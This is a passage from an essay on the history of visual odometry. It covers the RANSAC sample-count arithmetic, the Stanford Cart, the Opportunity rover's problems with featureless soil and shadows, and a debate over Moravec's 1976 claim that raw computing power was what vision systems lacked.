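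The method works if at least one of the random samples contains only correct matches. If a proportion *w* of the matches is correct, the chance that a sample of six is free of errors is *w*⁶, and the number of samples needed for a 99 percent chance of at least one good sample is

*samples = log 0.01 ÷ log (1 − w⁶)*

| Correct matches | Chance that six are all correct | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
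| 90% | 53% | 7 |
| 75% | 18% | 24 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 293 |

With RANSAC, a program can tolerate errors in half its matches if it tries about 300 samples. If calculating and checking each motion took 5,000 instructions, 293 samples would have taken the Cart's computer, a KL-10, less than a second, and each of the Cart's steps took 10 to 15 minutes. But Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles of SRI didn't publish RANSAC until 1981, two years after the Cart's runs, so for this part of the problem the Cart lacked a method rather than computing power.

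Other problems remained after both computers and methods improved. Opportunity landed on a plain of fine soil that looked almost as featureless in its wide-angle cameras as the white cardboard had to the Cart, so it had to use cameras with a narrower view to see enough texture. In sand, the engineers pointed the cameras at the rover's wheel tracks. More computing could not have recovered detail that the pictures didn't contain. Shadows also remained a problem. By March 2005, the program had accepted one clearly wrong result as correct, and in that case it had mostly tracked features on the rover's own shadow.

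These examples count against Moravec's strong claim in 1976 that brute-force solutions were already known. By 2000 he expected robots to improve in small steps, as animals had evolved, and thought that this "demands no great theories or insights", though he allowed that they could help. The history of visual odometry fits this later view fairly well. RANSAC and Matthies's model of uncertainty were small steps that took ingenuity but did not require a new theory of intelligence.

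At the end of 2025, the computer vision researcher Samuel Albanie praised Moravec's 1976 essay in *Reflections on 2025*, a wide-ranging defence of computing power. He recalled spending months at Oxford designing vision systems by hand, only for a simple system trained with far more computing to beat his approach in early 2021. He concluded that Moravec had been right about the importance of raw computing power. In January 2026, the New Savanna blog post *The compute theory of everything* quoted the essay at length and replied that enough computing is necessary but not sufficient.

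Albanie's experience is good evidence that computing power can matter more than careful design. It is weaker evidence that Moravec's contemporaries already had the right methods, because the system that overtook Albanie's learned from a huge number of examples, while the essay's argument about vision concerned filters that people would program. It also shows a limit to McCarthy's objection that a known solution could be demonstrated by letting a slow computer run overnight. A finished program could be demonstrated that way, but a neural network first has to learn, and by Carlsmith's figures, training one object-recognition network would have taken a 1 MIPS computer more than 300,000 years.
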